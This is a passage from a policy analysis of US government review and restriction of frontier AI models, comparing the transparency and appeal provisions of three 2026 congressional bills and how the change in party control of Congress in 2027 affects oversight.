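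These proposals answer most of the arguments for secrecy. In the hospital example, the public would learn that officials had restricted a model because of its hacking ability, while the test, the flaw and the word "hospital" could stay secret. The proposals don't solve the problem of cooperation, because a company could still leave a voluntary program that publicised its failures.

Hickok concentrates on outside checks, objecting that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress. She also contrasts the reviews with drug approvals and vehicle safety, where the criteria are public and outsiders can eventually examine the records. She is right that those systems are easier to check, but published AI findings, unlike a published drug trial, could help someone attack a hospital. Her claim that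 nobody can use freedom of information requests goes too far, since an executive order can't suspend the Freedom of Information Act.

In a September letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation helped to organise, a coalition asked for less than De Mooy did. The coalition accepted that the White House might withhold some portions of the framework for confidentiality or national security, but asked it to publish the standards, requirements, structure and operational details. It argued that sharing these only with the largest companies would disadvantage smaller and open-source developers, and that Congress needed this information to write its own rules. This proposal is the easiest to defend because rules about access and storage reveal little about any model, but it would not have disclosed the hospital finding.

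### The bills in Congress

Three bills introduced in the summer of 2026 would create some of the duties the order lacks. The table shows the FRONTIER Act as introduced in July.

| Bill | Who must be told | What the public would get | Who would hear a challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Four congressional committees, within three days of an emergency order | Final orders and outside assessments, with redactions | The Commerce Department, then a federal court |
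| Secure A.I. Development Act | The NSA gets the model 21 days before release; committees get general reports on software flaws | A list of released models and an anonymised database of incidents | NIST would set rules for contesting registration |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | The Commerce Department within seven days; ten legislators within 48 hours or 30 days | No required publication | The Commerce Department, before it imposes a fine |

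#### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". Broadly, this means a risk that the model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. An attack on many hospitals might qualify, but the NSA's test alone would not show how many patients such an attack could harm.

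The bill comes closest to De Mooy's demand for written reasons. A provisional order would need a preliminary explanation, and a final order would need a written statement of the facts and reasons behind it. The committees would get both documents in unclassified form as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary. The list includes the commerce and judiciary committees in both chambers but omits the intelligence committees, which have the most experience with secret evidence.

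The bill would require the secretary to publish final orders, but not the provisional orders that come first and can last up to 45 days. A provisional order that lapsed without a final order could stay secret. The restrictions on Anthropic's models in June lasted less than three weeks, well under the 45-day limit.

A developer could ask for a hearing within ten days of a provisional order. The secretary would have 30 days to decide, and would have to justify the order and show the developer all the information behind it. The bill doesn't exempt classified information from this disclosure, so the secretary might have to get clearances for the developer's staff or avoid relying on the NSA's evidence. The secretary could also choose the hearing officer, which falls short of the independent appeal De Mooy wants. A court could generally review the order only once it became final.

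The bill would bar any other official, including the president, from restricting a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would prevent some improvised directives, but not those based on a lesser danger.

The largest developers would also have to hire licensed outside assessors, who would report at least every six months. The developer would publish a redacted version of each report and explain each kind of deletion. Federal officials and participating state attorneys general could challenge a redaction as too broad, but ordinary citizens could not. The government's copies would be exempt from freedom of information requests. These rules would protect companies' secrets fairly well, and because the assessments would be compulsory, companies could not withdraw from them.

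#### Warner's bill

Senator Mark Warner's bill, the *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), would address the problem of cooperation more directly by making access compulsory, with a fine of at least $100,000 for each day of violation. That minimum is small for a company earning billions, but the bill sets no maximum. The law could make a developer hand over a model, but it could not make the developer volunteer what its engineers suspect about the model.

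The bill's most useful idea for the hospital example is a secure facility where critical infrastructure operators and the companies that make their software could test a model against their systems before the model is released. The people who had to repair the flaw could then see it for themselves. Researchers could also use the facility, with limits on what they published to protect classified or proprietary information.

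A new risk board would include outside experts with top-secret clearances and could meet in closed session. It would develop ways to decide which capabilities are dangerous, so people outside the government could judge the tests without making them public. But the bill's testing provisions don't require the NSA to tell Congress or the public what it finds about a particular model.

#### The AI Incident Reporting Act

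The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) covers what developers know, including capabilities that could seriously help someone attack critical infrastructure. If the NSA told the hospital model's developer about its result on day 14, the developer would have to report it by day 21. If the risk was imminent or ongoing, the commerce secretary would then have 48 hours to inform Congress, so legislators could know by day 23. If the risk was less urgent, they might not know until day 51.

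The ten legislators are the party leaders in both chambers and six committee chairs. The list excludes the senior minority members of those committees, although the Gang of Eight includes the senior minority members of the two intelligence committees. In each chamber, the minority leader would be the only member outside the majority to receive the report.

To encourage candour, the bill exempts reports from freedom of information requests and limits their use against the company that made them. That is a reasonable trade for early warning, but the public would depend on what those ten legislators felt free to say.

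#### Where the bills stand

None of the three bills has become law. The FRONTIER Act went to two House committees on July 23. In September, its Republican sponsor, Jay Obernolte, hoped for a hearing in November (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported on December 4 that his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, had revised the bill so that it would no longer override stronger state laws, and that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version. The incident reporting bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee in June. Warner's bill was still at the introduction stage in late August (PolicyRisk, 2026, *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026*).

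Hashim and colleagues consider two newer proposals stronger. The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so the government would depend less on what companies choose to share. The draft has sponsors from both parties, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require a licence to release an advanced model.

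Anthropic has circulated a draft that would give developers more protection than any of these. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to stop a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A judge would therefore test the evidence before the restriction began rather than weeks later. Anthropic would benefit from that rule, and the rule could slow the government in a real emergency.

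### What changes in January 2027

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers from January, with at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173 and 56 Senate seats to 44. They will chair the committees, so they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without Republican votes. The administration could ignore requests from a few minority senators, but requests from committee chairs will be harder to dismiss. Democrats have not settled who would lead the work, and some incoming chairs oppose a special House committee on AI because they want to protect their own committees' role.

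A Democratic majority could also use the procedures for publishing secrets over the president's objection. The chambers wrote those rules for dealing with a hostile president, which a Democratic majority would face in 2027. But the majority would first need to obtain the finding, and the executive could delay handing it over or fight a subpoena in court. Publishing a dangerous detail to embarrass the president would also give agencies a good reason to share less.

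The president will still control classification, and his order will stand unless he changes it. The NSA's director will still decide which models are covered. Passing new laws will also remain difficult, as Wiblin explains. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House if every member votes, so Democrats would need at least 11 Republican senators and, on the current count, 31 Republican representatives.

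Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends. Wiblin sees signs that a rule requiring incident reports to Congress might attract enough support in both parties to survive a veto. Congress could also attach the rule to a bill the president needs, as it did in 2025 with its second order on COVID-19 records, which it added to the annual defence act.
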